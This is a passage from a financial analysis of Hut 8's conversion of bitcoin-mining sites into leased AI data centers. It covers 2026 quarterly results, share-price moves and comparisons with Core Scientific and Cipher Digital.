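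Hut 8 could lose up to $28 million of mining revenue a quarter until the machines restart. The new tenant will pay nothing until Hut 8 has finished at least part of the data center, so Hut 8's total revenue could drop in the first half of 2027. A drop of that size would result from the conversion and would not by itself mean the AI projects were in trouble.

The deadline also leaves less than six months between the miners' departure and the end of June, by which time Hut 8 hopes to finish. Crews may be able to start in parts of the site that are already free. If American Bitcoin leaves late, the tenant's rent will probably start late too.

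In return, the site should earn an estimated $308 million of rent in its first year. If the American Bitcoin payments are divided in proportion to power, this site's share would be about $205 million over roughly three years. Hut 8 can therefore afford the payments if it delivers the data center, though it still has to pay for the building.

### What is in the accounts

Mining brings in nearly all of Hut 8's revenue, but changes in bitcoin's price often decide whether the company reports a profit. US accounting rules require a company to revalue its bitcoin every quarter and count the change as a gain or loss, even if it sells none of it.

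In the first quarter of 2026, Hut 8 had $71 million of revenue and a net loss of $253.1 million. The loss included $295.7 million of unrealized losses on digital assets, according to the news site Parameter. Without those, Hut 8 would have shown a profit of about $43 million, but that figure is a poor measure of business performance because it also includes taxes and any one-off gains.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
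|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8's revenue | $71.0 million | $74.9 million | $71.1 million |
| Bitcoin mining | Most of $66 million in compute revenue | $67.0 million | $63.4 million |
| Rent from AI leases | None | None | None |
| Profit or loss | Hut 8 lost $253.1 million | American Bitcoin lost $57.2 million | American Bitcoin earned $126 million |

Little of Hut 8's "compute" revenue came from AI in the second quarter of 2026. The category covers bitcoin mining, AI chip rental through a subsidiary called Highrise AI, and ordinary cloud services, according to the company's results for the third quarter of 2025. Mining supplied $67.0 million of the $72.5 million in compute revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and AI chip rental and cloud services together brought in about $5.5 million.

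The third quarter looked much better than the first, even though mining had become less profitable. Griffin reported in *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results* (2026) that Hut 8 earned $0.98 a share, while analysts had expected a loss of $0.72. Revenue was below the analysts' forecast. American Bitcoin reported $221 million of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items, but its gross profit from mining was only $25.8 million. Most of the difference presumably came from a rise in the value of its bitcoin.

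Hut 8's revenue was also 15% lower than a year before. It was $83.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, including $64.2 million from American Bitcoin, according to Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Mining revenue hardly changed over the year, so nearly all of the decline came from the rest of the business. In the same 12 months, Hut 8 signed AI leases worth $26.6 billion.

Hut 8 could return to a loss in the fourth quarter. Bitcoin fell from about $80,100 on 4 November to $61,200 on 1 December, which would cut the value of the 8,427 coins that American Bitcoin held in September by about $159 million. The reported change will depend on how bitcoin's price on 31 December compares with its price on 30 September.

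Such swings will continue after the tenants start paying. The first-quarter loss on digital assets was almost as large as one quarter's estimated opening rent from River Bend, Phase 1 and the December site combined. As long as Hut 8 consolidates American Bitcoin, changes in bitcoin's price could hide how well the data centers are doing. Rental income and cash received from tenants will therefore be more useful than net income for judging Beacon Point.

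### How the share price reacted

Hut 8's shares rose 37% on 6 May, according to Parameter. The company also reported a first-quarter loss that day, with revenue about $8 million below analysts' forecasts, but investors evidently cared much more about the lease.

Hut 8's shares closed at $45.95 on 5 November, the day after the third-quarter results, according to Jones's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). A week later they closed at $61.97, up 35%. That rise was about as large as the one on the day of the Beacon Point announcement, but it came without a new AI lease from Hut 8. The shares then fell 9.5% during trading on 13 November, according to Ryder's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 9.5%* (2026).

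Hut 8's shares no longer simply follow bitcoin. Bitcoin was falling during that November week. On 1 December, with bitcoin near $61,000, the shares rose 12% on news of the third tenant, according to CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026). Investors seem to value the company largely for rent it has not begun to collect, so a missed handover could lower the share price well before it affected reported revenue.

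### How much AI rent has arrived

Hut 8 has leased about 1,530 MW of utility capacity to AI tenants but receives no rent on it yet. It has changed what it builds and which customers it signs, but it still depends on bitcoin for income. The earliest rent is due in the second quarter of 2027, from River Bend or the December site.

If Hut 8 keeps to its dates, AI rent could overtake mining as its largest source of revenue by the third quarter of 2027, even before Beacon Point contributes much. The December lease alone should bring in about $77 million a quarter once the tenant is paying full rent, compared with $63.4 million from all of American Bitcoin's mining in the third quarter of 2026.

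Core Scientific, the former miner behind the delayed Denton data center, is much further along. It was billing tenants for 485 MW on 30 September 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Its quarterly revenue from housing customers' computers was $215.4 million, about 92% of total revenue and more than 14 times the figure a year earlier.

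Core Scientific signed its first large AI contracts, with CoreWeave, in June 2024. More than a year later, in the third quarter of 2025, this business brought in only $15 million. Most of the growth came in the following 12 months as the company delivered more capacity. Hut 8's revenue could follow a similar path, staying low for a year or more after signing and then rising steeply. Delays like Core Scientific's could easily push back the start of that rise.

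The 485 MW represents more than $700 million of revenue a year on average, or about $120 per kilowatt a month, close to Hut 8's estimated opening rent of $125 at Beacon Point. The comparison is approximate because the contracts may treat power and other costs differently, but it suggests that AI tenants pay rents of this size once they have usable space.

Core Scientific reported about $1.18 billion of net income for the quarter, but that included a gain from a change in the value of its warrants, which give holders the right to buy shares. Its adjusted EBITDA was $133.6 million, while it spent $985.1 million on construction and equipment in the same three months. Even a miner with hundreds of megawatts in use can therefore need a lot of outside money while it expands.

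Cipher Digital is between the two. It recorded its first AI lease revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Hut 8 could report its first in mid-2027.
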